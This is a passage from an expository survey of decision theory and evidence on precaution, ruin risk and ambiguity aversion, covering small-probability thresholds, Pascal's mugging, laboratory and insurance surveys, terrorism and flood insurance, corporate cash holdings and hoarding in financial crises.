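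They reply to the charge of paralysis that a road accident kills one person and does not spread, so crossing the street is not a ruin problem. For the same reason, they recommend severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power in small quantities. This deals with Harsanyi's traveller, but not with a choice in which every option might be ruinous. Imagine a society with a background risk of ruin of 0.1% a year, say from pandemics. A new technology would halve that risk but has a one-off 5% chance of causing ruin itself. Adopting it would raise the society's chance of lasting a thousand years from 37% to 58%. A rule against any action that could be ruinous would forbid the technology, and so make ruin more likely in this case.

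Taleb and colleagues distrust endless spending on protection. They call preventive intervention dangerous because it may create new risks, and they prefer to remove whatever causes the threat. On their account, people gain safety mostly by giving up benefits.

Repetition can still make a large difference to how much an agent should spend on safety. In an example that is not in their paper, an agent has a fixed yearly income of R coins and utility proportional to the coins it doesn't spend on safety. Spending x coins on safety every year lowers its yearly chance of ruin to 1/(1 + x), so it can expect to last 1 + x years. If it counts every future year equally, it should maximise (1 + x)(R − x). The table compares this agent with one that gives each year 96% of the weight of the year before.

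| Yearly income | Share spent on safety, all years equal | Share spent, 96% weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.5% |

When this agent faced the danger only once, the share of income it spent on safety shrank towards zero as it grew richer. If it faces the danger every year and doesn't discount the future, it spends half its income on safety at any level of wealth, because one more coin a year always buys one more expected year. Even a modest discount on the future ends this pattern. The ruin argument therefore supports open-ended hedging only for very patient agents, though for them it does so even when the odds are known and they have no aversion to ambiguity.

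### Ignoring small probabilities

Taleb and colleagues' treatment of nose-scratching is an example of the general proposal to ignore any probability below some threshold. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in ten thousand. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, a risk such men do not worry about.

A threshold would let a cautious agent stop, but whether a risk falls below it depends on how the agent divides up its risks. A 1% yearly chance of ruin is about one in 36,000 each day. Someone who applied Buffon's rule every morning would always ignore that risk, yet would have a 63% chance of ruin within a century. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that engineers who ignored one-in-a-million chances might build a reactor in which each of many components had that chance, on any day, of causing a catastrophe. With a thousand such components,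 the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 31%.

The natural fix is to add up the small risks before applying the threshold. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2020 that the rule has a problem with or without this change. If people apply it to risks one at a time, following it can mean ignoring a set of risks that together make somebody's death certain. If they must add up every risk first, ordinary people with limited information cannot use it. Adding up the risks also makes the rule less able to end precaution, because a society that expects to exist for thousands of years will find few dangers whose total risk falls below one in ten thousand.

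### Putting safety first

The opposite proposal gives avoiding catastrophe lexical priority. This means an agent picks whichever option has the lowest chance of catastrophe, and considers everything else only to break ties.

This produces an open-ended demand for protection. If another coin always makes catastrophe slightly less likely, the agent spends every coin it has, as the paperclip machine did after finishing its paperclips. This happens even when the agent knows the odds. The danger of poverty does little to limit the spending. Suppose enemies could destroy the agent with probability 1/(1 + s) if it spends s coins on guards, and famine could destroy it with probability 1/(1 + f) if it spends f coins on food. It splits its fortune equally between the two, and since it buys the food to protect itself from famine, it still spends everything on protection.

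Few writers endorse the rule in full. Nick Bostrom came close in 2002 with "maxipok", the advice to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, but he offered it only as a rule of thumb because there are other moral aims. Harsanyi's continuity objection applies to the rule too, since an agent who followed it would give up everything else it values to lower the chance of disaster by one part in a trillion. In 2006 Martin Peterson developed a similar objection into a proof that a precautionary rule of this kind conflicts with other requirements on rational choice, including one that lets a sufficiently small risk of disaster be outweighed. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* (2017), by Thomas Boyer-Kassem, challenges the proof on the ground that disasters and ordinary goods may have no common scale, in which case there is no reason to expect one to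 outweigh the other. This reply defends the rule's coherence and leaves its demand for protection unlimited.

Combining the two proposals gives a finite answer. If the merchant cared only about preventing theft but ignored chances of one in ten thousand or less, he would spend 9,999 coins on guards for his single house and no more, however rich he became. However, his willingness to pay would stop abruptly, since he would give up his last coin to bring the chance from slightly above the threshold down to it, but would pay nothing to reduce it further.

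### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Someone who rejects both thresholds and lexical priority can multiply probabilities by stakes, as expected utility requires. If the stakes have no limit, she is vulnerable to the extortion that Bostrom described in 2009 as "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward for her wallet. He could also threaten an astronomical harm. However little she believes him, he can name a figure large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility.

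Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that the difficulty arises even without strange stories. Suppose a person will always cut her chance of a prize by 1% of its current value if the prize becomes vastly larger. If she starts with a guaranteed prize, about 1,400 such exchanges leave her with a chance of less than one in a million of winning the final prize. If her preferences are transitive, she must prefer that tiny chance to the guaranteed prize. To avoid this, she has to refuse one of the exchanges, however large the new prize, or give up transitivity.

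A floor on utility lets her refuse the mugger without setting a threshold. In Weitzman's terms, if death is as bad as losing 1,000 years of consumption, she would pay about one ten-millionth of her consumption to remove a one-in-ten-billion danger. Even if all far-fetched dangers, including those she cannot imagine, had a combined probability of one in a million, she would pay at most 0.1% of her consumption to remove them all.

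A drawback of the floor is that it makes very large disasters count almost equally. Suppose she measures the badness of a disaster as d/(d + 1), where d is the number of deaths in millions. A disaster that kills a billion people then scores 0.9990, and one that kills eight billion scores 0.9999. She would accept the second in place of the first if its probability were 0.1% lower. Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that people who refuse to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide their choices must accept something worse, such as judgements that change because of distant events their actions cannot affect.

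## Laboratory and survey evidence on attitudes to unknown probabilities

The worst-case planner will give up money to avoid unknown odds. Since Ellsberg described his urn in 1961, economists and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments to test whether real people do the same. In 1992 Colin Camerer and Martin Weber reviewed the early experiments and found that people typically gave up 10% to 20% of a bet's expected value to avoid unknown odds.

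### Who dislikes unknown odds, and when

Most of these experiments copied Ellsberg's examples, in which people have a moderate chance of winning something. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviews a wider range of experiments, and a fourfold pattern has emerged from that literature. People tend to avoid unknown odds for moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and often prefer them for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. A rare disaster is an unlikely loss, so researchers expect people to be averse to unknown odds in that case.

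Few researchers had tested all four cases with the same design before Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann did so with 501 people in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), a working paper that became *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018). Each subject received €20 and picked a colour before learning the rules, so that nobody could suspect the experimenters of rigging the draw. An opaque bag held 100 chips of two colours, or of up to ten, in a mix that even the experimenters did not know. The subject chose between betting on her colour from that bag and betting on a bag with a known mix, where her chance of winning was exactly 50% or 10%. In a second stage, Kocher and colleagues measured the known chance of winning that she considered as good as a bet on the unknown bag. They counted her as neutral if that chance was within a few percentage points of 50% or 10%.

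| Bet | Usual finding | Chose the unknown bag, all subjects | Neutral in the second stage | Chose the unknown bag, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | Aversion | 39% of 72 | 63% | 15% of 26 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | Preference | 58% of 71 | 70% | 71% of 21 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | Preference | 48% of 73 | 78% | 65% of 17 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | Aversion | 63% of 73 | 67% | 28% of 25 |

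The top row shows Ellsberg's case, and even there the effect was small. The median subject found the unknown bag as good as a known 48% chance of winning, so she would give up about 40 cents of a bet worth €10 on average to avoid the unknown odds. Some earlier experiments had found an equivalent known chance near 30%, which means giving up about €4.

The case in the bottom row is the closest to a disaster. Most people in that case preferred the unknown bag, contrary to the usual finding. Aversion appeared only after Kocher and colleagues set aside the neutral subjects. Of the remaining 25, 18 chose the known odds. The median member of this group treated the unknown bag like a known 15% chance of loss. If she valued money in proportion to its amount, she would pay €3 to avoid a loss with a fair price of €2. So the attitude that matters most for protection was moderate and came from 18 of 73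 people. The result is also fragile, because it depends on dropping two thirds of the subjects.

Real decisions usually mix gains and losses. When Kocher and colleagues offered a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10, 58% of subjects chose the bag with unknown odds, but results from the second stage suggested they were averse to them. Their only consistent finding for mixed bets was that people preferred unknown odds when they would probably lose.

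### Portfolios instead of single bets

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyse an experiment by David Ahn and others that shows how much people buy of a safer asset. A choice between two bags mainly shows which one they prefer. Each of 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, at prices that changed from round to round. Each asset paid out in a different one of three possible states. One state had a known chance of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions, like the black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn.

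A subject could avoid the ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two uncertain assets, because she would then receive the same sum whichever of their states occurred. This hedge works like the coin toss in the urn example, except that it is free only when the two prices are equal. Worst-case planners should hold equal amounts over a range of prices, for the same reason that the woman in the fire example bought exactly full cover at any price between 1 and 10 cents.

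Dembo and colleagues measured how well each theory fits a subject by the most she would waste, as a share of her budget, if the theory described what she wanted. Expected utility with equal odds on the three states fitted 28.6% of subjects to within a tenth of their budgets. They then compared two broader accounts. One puts a weight on the worst prior and the rest on the best, like the rule with weight κ in the fire example. The other keeps a single set of probabilities but drops some of the other requirements of expected utility. The first was the better fit for 42.9% of subjects and the second for 44.8%. When each subject was matched with the better-fitting account, half were fitted to within a tenth.

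The best-fitting weights on the worst case (κ) were concentrated just above one half, and a weight of exactly one half implies no ambiguity aversion. With a κ of 0.55, the woman who thinks the chance of fire is between 1% and 10% would pay about 6 cents for her last dollar of cover, compared with 5.5 cents if κ were one half and 10 cents if she planned only for the worst. These results therefore give little support to maxmin as a description of the average person, though subjects differed widely. Their choices were also about as consistent with expected utility as those of people in a matching experiment who knew all three probabilities.

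### What people offer for insurance

In a 1989 study of ambiguity in insurance, Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther asked economically sophisticated subjects, including professional actuaries, to set prices as consumers and as firms. When a loss was unlikely, both sides named higher prices if the probability was vague. This aversion weakened as losses became more likely, and consumers preferred vagueness when a loss was very likely. Firms were more averse than consumers. In this experiment, vagueness about a rare loss raised the demand for insurance, but it had a larger effect on the price firms required to supply it.

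Two large surveys of the general public have since reached opposite conclusions about buyers. Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial surveyed about 4,500 members of a representative American panel for *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance* (2021), a preliminary draft. Each respondent imagined owning a machine that paid $5 if it survived undamaged, and stated the most she would pay to insure it. A computer drew a price at random, and she bought the insurance at that price if it was no higher than her offer. Her offer determined whether she bought but not what she paid, so she had no reason to misstate it. She made five offers for known chances of damage and five for chances known only to lie within a range. One group, for example, faced a 5% chance and then a range from 1% to 9%.

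Respondents offered more when they saw a range. For small chances of damage, the extra was as much as 100% of the fair price (the average loss). It was larger for wide ranges than narrow ones and shrank as damage became more likely. A companion paper by Serrano-Padial and co-authors found a similar increase in all three of its settings.

It is less clear that ignorance of the odds caused the increase. Gandhi and colleagues told half of the respondents that every number in the range was equally likely, so anyone who could do the calculation knew that the overall chance was the middle of the range. This group's increase was about as large as that of the group that saw only the range. Someone who planned purely for the worst case would treat the two situations differently, because a stated distribution leaves only one prior. The respondents may have been paying to avoid a complicated description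 as much as an unknown probability.

Careless answers could also inflate the result. Someone who makes a mistake about a risk with a fair price of 2 cents on the dollar can offer at most 2 cents too little, but up to 98 cents too much. If ranges confuse people more than single numbers do, average offers will rise even if nobody dislikes ambiguity. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the answers contained substantial randomness. However, they found similar patterns in a companion experiment with about 120 students in Wisconsin and in data from earlier laboratory studies.

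They also found that people who paid the most above the fair price for known risks tended to add the least when the odds were vague. The correlation was between −0.24 and −0.35, and it remained after correcting for errors in the answers. Kocher and colleagues found no significant correlation in their sample. Neither result suggests that the people most afraid of known risks are also the most afraid of unknown ones, a pattern one might expect in people with an extreme demand for protection.

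### A windstorm with uncertain odds

Dupont-Courtade (2012), in *Insurance demand under ambiguity and conflict for extreme risks*, used a larger loss and a smaller probability. She asked a representative sample of 1,472 people in France to imagine that two experts had estimated the chance of a windstorm causing €100,000 of damage to a company's buildings. Depending on the scenario, the experts agreed on a number, agreed on a range, or disagreed. The average estimate was always 1.25%, so the fair price was €1,250. Respondents, who had no real money at stake, could refuse to insure or name the highest price they would pay.

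The table adds two columns to her results. One counts each refusal as an offer of zero. The other gives the price a worst-case planner would offer if the planner valued money in proportion to its amount.

| Experts' estimate | Refused to insure | Average offer, buyers only | Average offer, everyone | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1.25% | 25.5% | €1,920 | €1,430 | €1,250 |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | 26.2% | €1,632 | €1,204 | €2,000 |
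| Both say 0.1% to 2.4% | 28.7% | €1,846 | €1,316 | €2,400 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | 27.4% | €1,763 | €1,280 | €2,000 |
| One says 0.1%, the other 2.4% | 31.8% | €1,709 | €1,166 | €2,400 |

Every kind of vagueness lowered the average offer, whereas it would have risen by at least 60% if respondents had planned for the worst. Refusals were most common when the experts disagreed the most. Dupont-Courtade suggests that people put more trust in the lower estimate and treated it as zero. Many respondents also commented that they distrusted insurers, complaining that companies exaggerate dangers to charge more and then avoid paying claims.

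Offers varied widely around the averages. Nearly 70% of those willing to buy offered less than €1,000, which is below the fair price, so a minority with very high offers pulled the average up. Earlier experiments on unlikely losses, which Dupont-Courtade cites, found a similar split between people who ignore the danger and people who pay far more than the expected loss. If some people's demand for protection never ends, they are more likely to be in the second group than to resemble the average respondent.

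Several differences between the surveys could explain why they disagree. The Americans could lose real money, but only $5, and they had no insurance company to distrust. The smallest average probability of loss they faced was 2%, and the computer gave them no rival experts to choose between. The French respondents faced a familiar hazard, and those who had experienced windstorms were more willing to insure. Neither survey is clearly the better guide to attitudes toward rare catastrophes. The losses and probabilities in the French survey are closer to those of a catastrophe, but its respondents may not have thought hard about a price they would never pay.

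Dupont-Courtade also asked about a pollution accident that would cost a company €2 million, with the same probabilities. When the experts agreed, buyers offered €14,625 on average, 58% of the fair price. The loss was 20 times as large as in the windstorm case, but the offers were less than eight times as large. The two hazards also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the size of the loss. Still, it does not suggest that demand for protection rises in proportion to the danger.

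### The price of a policy that may not pay

In 1997 Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Amos Tversky studied probabilistic insurance, a policy with a small chance of not paying. People in their surveys wanted a premium cut of more than 20% to compensate for a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay.

Expected utility theory justifies a much smaller cut in the premium. The woman in the fire example would pay up to $1.38 for full cover if she knew that the chance of a fire was 2%. If the policy fails to pay one claim in a hundred, her chance of an uninsured fire is 0.02%, and she would pay up to $1.36. The defect lowers what she would pay by about 1%, although she is risk-averse.

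Wakker, Thaler and Tversky explained the larger cut by the way people weight probabilities. Gandhi and colleagues use one version of this idea, a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec. An outcome with probability p receives the weight

π(p) = e^(−β(−log p)^α)

With α below 1, the formula exaggerates small probabilities, by a larger factor the smaller they are. If β is 1 and α is 0.65, a 2% chance of fire counts as 8.8% and a 0.02% chance counts as 1.8%. If the woman uses these weights and values money in proportion to its amount, she would pay $4.42 for full cover and $3.52, or 20% less, for the policy that may not pay. If she instead doubled every small probability, as the simple form of Buchak's theory roughly does, she would pay only about 1% less for that policy than for full cover.

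These weights give complete safety a special appeal. The woman would pay 89 cents to remove the last 0.02% chance of a fire, even though that chance costs her an average of one cent. Once it is gone, she has no more protection to buy.

The appeal of complete safety can also reduce spending when complete safety is not available. A vaccine that might not work or a shelter that might not hold resembles an insurance policy that may not pay, and people who mark down such a policy by a fifth may undervalue these as well. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* models a buyer who does not know how likely her insurer is to honour the contract, and predicts that she buys less insurance the more averse to ambiguity she is. This fits the comments of the distrustful French respondents, though Dupont-Courtade did not measure how averse to ambiguity each of them was.

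### Information and expertise

If evidence makes people less averse to ambiguity, their extra demand for protection should fade as they learn. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) tested whether evidence reduces this aversion in *Learning under ambiguity*, a working paper with the same title as Epstein and Schneider's theory paper. They published a later version in 2018. Their subjects, 64 finance students in Rotterdam, set selling prices for options on real companies that had recently joined the New York Stock Exchange. An option paid up to €20 depending on whether the share price rose, fell or barely moved on its 21st trading day. The students knew nothing about the first shares, but saw five days of returns for another and 20 days for the last.

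Baillon and colleagues separated pessimism, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes, from insensitivity, which means giving unlikely and fairly likely events weights that are too similar. When students saw 20 days of returns, the median measure of insensitivity fell from 0.32 to 0.19, compared with the zero that expected utility implies. Seeing only five days made no clear difference, perhaps because new shares are so volatile in their first week. After correction for these attitudes, the students' beliefs were close to how often such shares had risen or fallen.

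These numbers can also be interpreted as sets of priors. By one of the estimates, a student who considered an event one-third likely acted as if its chance could be anywhere from 22% to 57% when she had no information. After a month of returns, the range narrowed to 27% to 45%, as theories of learning predict.

Pessimism was close to zero from the start and didn't change with more data. The students who were more pessimistic without information generally remained so with it. More data therefore reduced the uncertainty these students perceived but did not change their attitude towards it. The method may understate pessimism, because people often ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Finance students may also be comfortable with shares. The effect of information is not settled, because the experiment mentioned earlier on violations of the sure-thing principle found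 that data did not reduce them.

Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti ran an experiment with policymakers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, published in 2020, and found that they were generally averse to ambiguity. Policymakers with more quantitative skill responded differently to compound risks, like the ranges with equally likely numbers in the American survey, but not to unknown probabilities, which makes it harder to dismiss the aversion as bad arithmetic. Students in a laboratory gave similar results. Hogarth and Kunreuther's actuaries had also charged more for vague risks, so expertise does not seem to remove the aversion, at least in people whose job is to consider what could go wrong.

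### What the stakes and designs leave out

Kocher and colleagues' subjects could lose only the €20 they had just received, and the American subjects could lose only a $5 prize. A person can dislike unknown odds on such sums without being willing to give up a tenth of her income to avoid them. When researchers raise the loss to €100,000, they have to make it hypothetical. Most of the probabilities are also too high to represent rare dangers. Kocher and colleagues used a 10% chance of loss, but people might fear a danger with a 0.1% yearly chance more, or not at all.

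Participants in these experiments make a few separate decisions in an hour or less. They do not pay premiums year after year without a claim, see a neighbour's house burn, or decide whether to add to savings that already cover every danger they know. The insurance experiments also allow no more than full cover against one named loss, where even the worst-case planner stops, so they cannot show whether people would keep adding to a general reserve. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found only limited and mixed evidence that attitudes measured in the laboratory predict behaviour elsewhere.

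The largest gap in the evidence concerns wealth. The total and share tests both depend on what happens as resources grow, but the surveys only compare richer and poorer people. Gandhi and colleagues found that respondents at most income levels switched from overpaying to underpaying for known risks at about the same probability, roughly 60%. In the French survey, income did not significantly affect the decision to insure once Dupont-Courtade controlled for age, education and experience. But everyone faced the same loss, so a rich respondent who made the same offer as a poor one was spending a smaller share of her income. To test for open-ended hedging, an experimenter would have to give the same people larger and larger budgets, let them buy protection against more than one danger, and vary whether the dangers grow with the budget.

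## The record of insurers, households and firms

Insurers, homeowners and company treasurers face losses that could ruin them, pay for protection year after year, and have budgets that change. Their behaviour can therefore show whether protection keeps pace with wealth, which laboratory experiments could not. But these cases were not experiments, so the effect of unknown odds is always mixed with other causes.

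### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in most standard business policies without naming it or charging for it. The attacks cost them and their reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) about $32.5 billion. In the Cato Institute's *Terrorism Insurance 2005* (2005), Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan report that Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover before the attacks. Afterwards insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year.

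The price of each million dollars of cover had risen about 276-fold, from $167 to $46,000. If both prices were fair, the yearly chance of an attack that destroyed everything insured had risen from one in 6,000 to one in 22. The airport paid because it could not operate without cover, so its purchase is weak evidence of how frightened its managers were. Another firm paid $900,000 for $9 million of cover, which implies a yearly chance of one in ten. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan call such odds unrealistic.

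Unknown probabilities were one reason that insurers withdrew from terrorism coverage. Actuaries can count past storms, but terrorists change their targets in response to protection, and governments keep much of the relevant data secret. *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing* (Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, 2018) reports that underwriters in a 1993 survey asked for 1.43 to 1.77 times as much to insure a factory against an earthquake when the probability and the loss were vague. In a later experiment with hurricane and flood damage, the increase was about 30%.

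Markups of that size explain very little of a 276-fold rise. The old price was far too low, because insurers had treated a large attack as too unlikely to consider. They had also lost much of their capital in the attacks and in a falling stock market, and few reinsurers would share future losses. *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012) describes the episode as hard to reconcile with the economic theory of insurance, since some firms could not buy cover at any price.

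Worst-case reasoning by sellers would help to explain it. After the attacks, many insurers looked at how much they had insured in one place without considering how likely a loss was. In the fire example, 10 cents per dollar of cover was the most that a homeowner who assumed the worst would pay and the least that a seller who assumed the worst would accept, which leaves almost no room for a bargain. If the insurer is more fearful than the homeowner, as Hogarth and Kunreuther's subjects were when they set prices as firms, there is no trade. Ambiguity aversion then leaves people with less protection, however much they want.

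By early 2002, 45 states had let insurers exclude terrorism from every policy except workers' compensation. Late that year Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and promises federal money after a large attack. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the 2025 terms apply once an attack has cost the industry more than $200 million. Each insurer bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $500 million of losses would pay $260 million, and the government $240 million. The scheme stops at $100 billion of losses a year, so an insurer knows the most it can lose.

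The price of terrorism cover fell quickly, from about 10% of the cost of property insurance in early 2003 to about 3.5% by the third quarter of 2004. The share of businesses buying it rose from between 20% and 30% to about half, and later settled near 60% among larger firms. Government alerts and fear of lawsuits also encouraged buyers, and lenders required cover on 94% of the commercial mortgage debt in one survey. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2011) compared the purchases of more than 1,800 large American companies and found that, once insurers would quote a price, demand for terrorism cover was not very different from demand for ordinary property cover, even though the odds of an attack were unknown.

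The firms' spending fails the share test. Insurance cover is limited to the value of what a firm could lose, and its price fell as years passed without a major attack. Firms were also reluctant to spend on making attacks less likely or less harmful. They lacked the information to judge such measures, thought national security was the government's job, and knew that a neighbour's carelessness could undo their precautions. For example, guards at the World Trade Center could not have made up for a security failure at Boston's airport.

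The public scheme has been more persistent. Congress passed it as a three-year measure, and its sponsors say it has never had a claim. In June the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both versions would extend the scheme by seven years, but they set different thresholds, which the two chambers had not yet reconciled when Rosanes (2026) wrote *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*.

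Federal protection has lasted more than two decades without a claim, but it has covered a shrinking part of the risk. In 2003 an insurer had to bear losses equal to 7% of its premiums before federal help began, and since 2007 the figure has been 20%. The scheme applied to $314.1 billion of premiums in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), so an attack that hit all insurers in proportion to their premiums would cost them about $63 billion before the government paid anything. That is roughly twice what they lost in 2001, without adjusting for inflation.

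### Floods and earthquakes

Insurers also withdrew after natural disasters. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, they prepared to cancel windstorm cover, and the state limited how many policies each company could drop. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, insurers refused to renew earthquake policies in California, which led to a state-run insurer two years later. The odds of natural disasters are much better known than those of terrorism, though, and the shortage of buyers is more striking than the shortage of insurers.

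About 4% of American homeowners have flood insurance. In the county around Asheville, North Carolina, about 1% of households had it when Hurricane Helene flooded the area in 2024. Katherine Wagner estimated in 2022 that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk flood zones were insured, even though their premiums were about two thirds of their expected losses. For example, a homeowner who expects to lose $1,500 a year on average could remove the risk for $1,000. A risk-averse owner with accurate beliefs should buy insurance at that price, and one who plans for the worst should want it even more.

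Earthquake cover is less of a bargain. California requires its public insurer to charge enough to cover expected claims and costs, and a common deductible is 15% of the insured value, so the owner of a $500,000 house pays for the first $75,000 of damage. Roughly a third of insured homes had earthquake cover around the time of the 1994 Northridge earthquake, compared with between 10% and 15% in recent years. Some of the owners who decline it may be right that it isn't worth the price.

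For floods, economists have several explanations:

- **Neglect.** People may treat a small enough chance as zero, as many of the French respondents offered windstorm cover seemed to do. A house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 74% chance of staying dry for 30 years, so most owners never see a reason to think about it.
- **Outside help.** Owners may expect the government to pay for repairs. Carolyn Kousky and colleagues found in 2018 that federal disaster grants reduced how much cover people bought, but not how many people bought it.
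- **Little to lose.** An owner with $30,000 of equity in a $300,000 house can walk away from a ruined building and leave most of the loss to the bank. This is one reason that the law makes many borrowers in flood zones insure.
- **Distrust or lack of money.** A household may doubt that the insurer will pay, or may need this month's premium for rent and food.

The timing of purchases suggests that people neglect flood risk. Justin Gallagher showed in 2014 that the number of flood policies jumps by about 9% in the year after a flood and then falls back to its old level. People in towns that stayed dry but share a television market with flooded ones also buy more, though the increase is only about a third as large. Seeing a flood on the news does not change their equity or income. It may make them expect more aid, but it certainly reminds them that floods happen. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues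 found in 2012 that the typical household kept its federal flood policy for only two to four years, although its house was still at risk.

Gallagher's data fit owners who forget, or never hear about, older floods, so their fear returns after each disaster and then fades. Simply learning from quiet years, as the merchant did when he dismissed his guards, does not easily explain this pattern. Thirty dry years should hardly change the estimate of someone who knows that official maps put the risk at 1%, because a 1% risk usually produces a record like that. Many households therefore turn down protection that is clearly worth its price, and their behaviour falls far short of passing either the total test or the share test.

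### Cash held by firms

Companies hold cash as a general reserve, much as households hold savings, so the size of any particular loss does not cap the amount. Treasurers might therefore hoard cash when the odds are unclear. Hieu Phan and colleagues found in 2019 that American firms hold more cash when an index of uncertainty about economic policy is high. They attributed this mainly to precaution and partly to delayed investment. However, the index counts newspaper articles, which also cover ordinary risks, so the result does not isolate the effect of unknown odds.

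Fear of unknown odds can also push cash holdings down. Breuer, Rieger and Soypak (2017), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Ambiguity Aversion*, found that investors who are more averse to ambiguity value a firm's cash less, and that managers respond by holding less of it. Their explanation is that firms keep cash to pay for future projects, which these investors value less because the odds of success are unknown. Suppose a firm has $10 million to spend on a new product next year. The product will return $13 million if it sells and $9 million if it does not, and investors put the chance of success between 30% and 70%. At 50%, the average return is $11 million, which beats the $10.5 million that a safe bond would pay. At 30%, it is only $10.2 million, so an investor who plans for the worst wants the cash paid out now.

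The two findings concern different people's fears. A manager who worries about next year's revenue wants a larger reserve, but a shareholder who worries about what the manager will do with the reserve wants a smaller one. For much the same reason, ambiguity aversion also had no consistent effect on saving when the return was uncertain.

The evidence is mixed on whether firms put a growing share of their assets into cash. Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz reported in 2009 that the average American industrial firm held 10.5% of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2% in 2006. They trace the rise to riskier revenues, smaller inventories and more spending on research. But the mix of firms changed over that period, so the averages do not track the same firms over time. Tim Opler and colleagues found in 1999 that large companies, which can borrow easily, tend to hold less cash relative to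 their other assets than small ones do. This suggests that a firm needs less cash in proportion to its size as it grows.

### Hoarding in financial crises

In a crisis, cautious investors can harm one another. *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode* (Caballero and Krishnamurthy, 2008) models traders who share cash in normal times but stop when something unfamiliar happens. The following example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers.

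A bank has many trading desks, each with $100 million. There is a 10% chance that a first wave of trouble hits half of them, chosen at random, and a 5% overall chance that a second wave follows and hits the other half. A desk in trouble needs cash at once, and its utility is the logarithm of the cash it gets. Each desk has a 5% chance of being hit first and a 2.5% chance of being hit second. Because a desk is twice as likely to be hit first, the desks agree to give $133 million to each desk hit first, which leaves $67 million for each desk hit second.

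Now suppose that each desk still knows the odds for the bank as a whole, and its own 7.5% chance of trouble, but no longer knows whether its trouble would come early or late. It thinks its chance of being hit second could be up to K higher or lower than 2.5%. Being second is worse, so a desk that plans for the worst assumes the higher figure. The best agreement for such desks satisfies

(φ₁/2 − K) · u′(c₁) = (φ₂/2 + K) · u′(c₂)

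where φ₁ and φ₂ are the chances of the first and second waves, c₁ and c₂ are the sums that desks get in each, and u′ is marginal utility. The two sums always add up to $200 million, because each wave hits half of the desks.

| Uncertainty K (percentage points) | Cash for a desk hit first | Cash for a desk hit second | Idle cash per desk if only one wave comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $133m | $67m | $33m |
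| 0.5 | $120m | $80m | $40m |
| 1.25 | $100m | $100m | $50m |
| 2 | $100m | $100m | $50m |

At 1.25 points, sharing has stopped and each desk keeps its own money. Any one desk's fear is reasonable, since it may really have a 3.75% chance of being hit second. But if every desk had that chance, the probability of a second wave would be 7.5%, and they all know it is 5%. Together the desks are preparing for a situation that cannot occur, and when a single wave comes, half of the bank's cash sits unused while the desks in trouble go short. Under the known odds, this is as bad for each desk as losing about $5.5 million.

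A central bank can reduce the waste by promising help only in the second wave. If it promises $20 million to each desk hit second, the desks will agree to pay $110 million to each desk hit first and $90 million to each desk hit second, which brings both to $110 million. Desks in the first wave then get $10 million more from their colleagues before the central bank has spent anything. If it promises the $20 million to the first wave instead, the desks move $10 million of their own money to the second, so half of the help ends up in the wave for which they were already holding too much. Caballero and Krishnamurthy conclude that a lender of last resort should be the last to help.

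Whether hoarding is a mistake depends on how welfare is measured. The central bank in the model measures people's welfare by the cash they end up with. If it instead gave peace of mind before the crisis as much weight as the people planning for it do, the hoarding would be efficient and the bank would have no reason to act. Caballero and Krishnamurthy defend the cash standard partly by imagining many such crises in a row, in which each desk would on average be neither early nor late.

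They match the model to four American episodes. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad defaulted on top-rated debt, and lenders shut many other companies out of the same market. In the crash of October 1987, dealers demanded wider margins and investors pulled back. In 1998, after Russia defaulted, trading firms found that markets they had thought unrelated fell together, and cash became scarce even in markets unconnected to Russia. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators feared that banks would hoard cash and disrupt the payments system.

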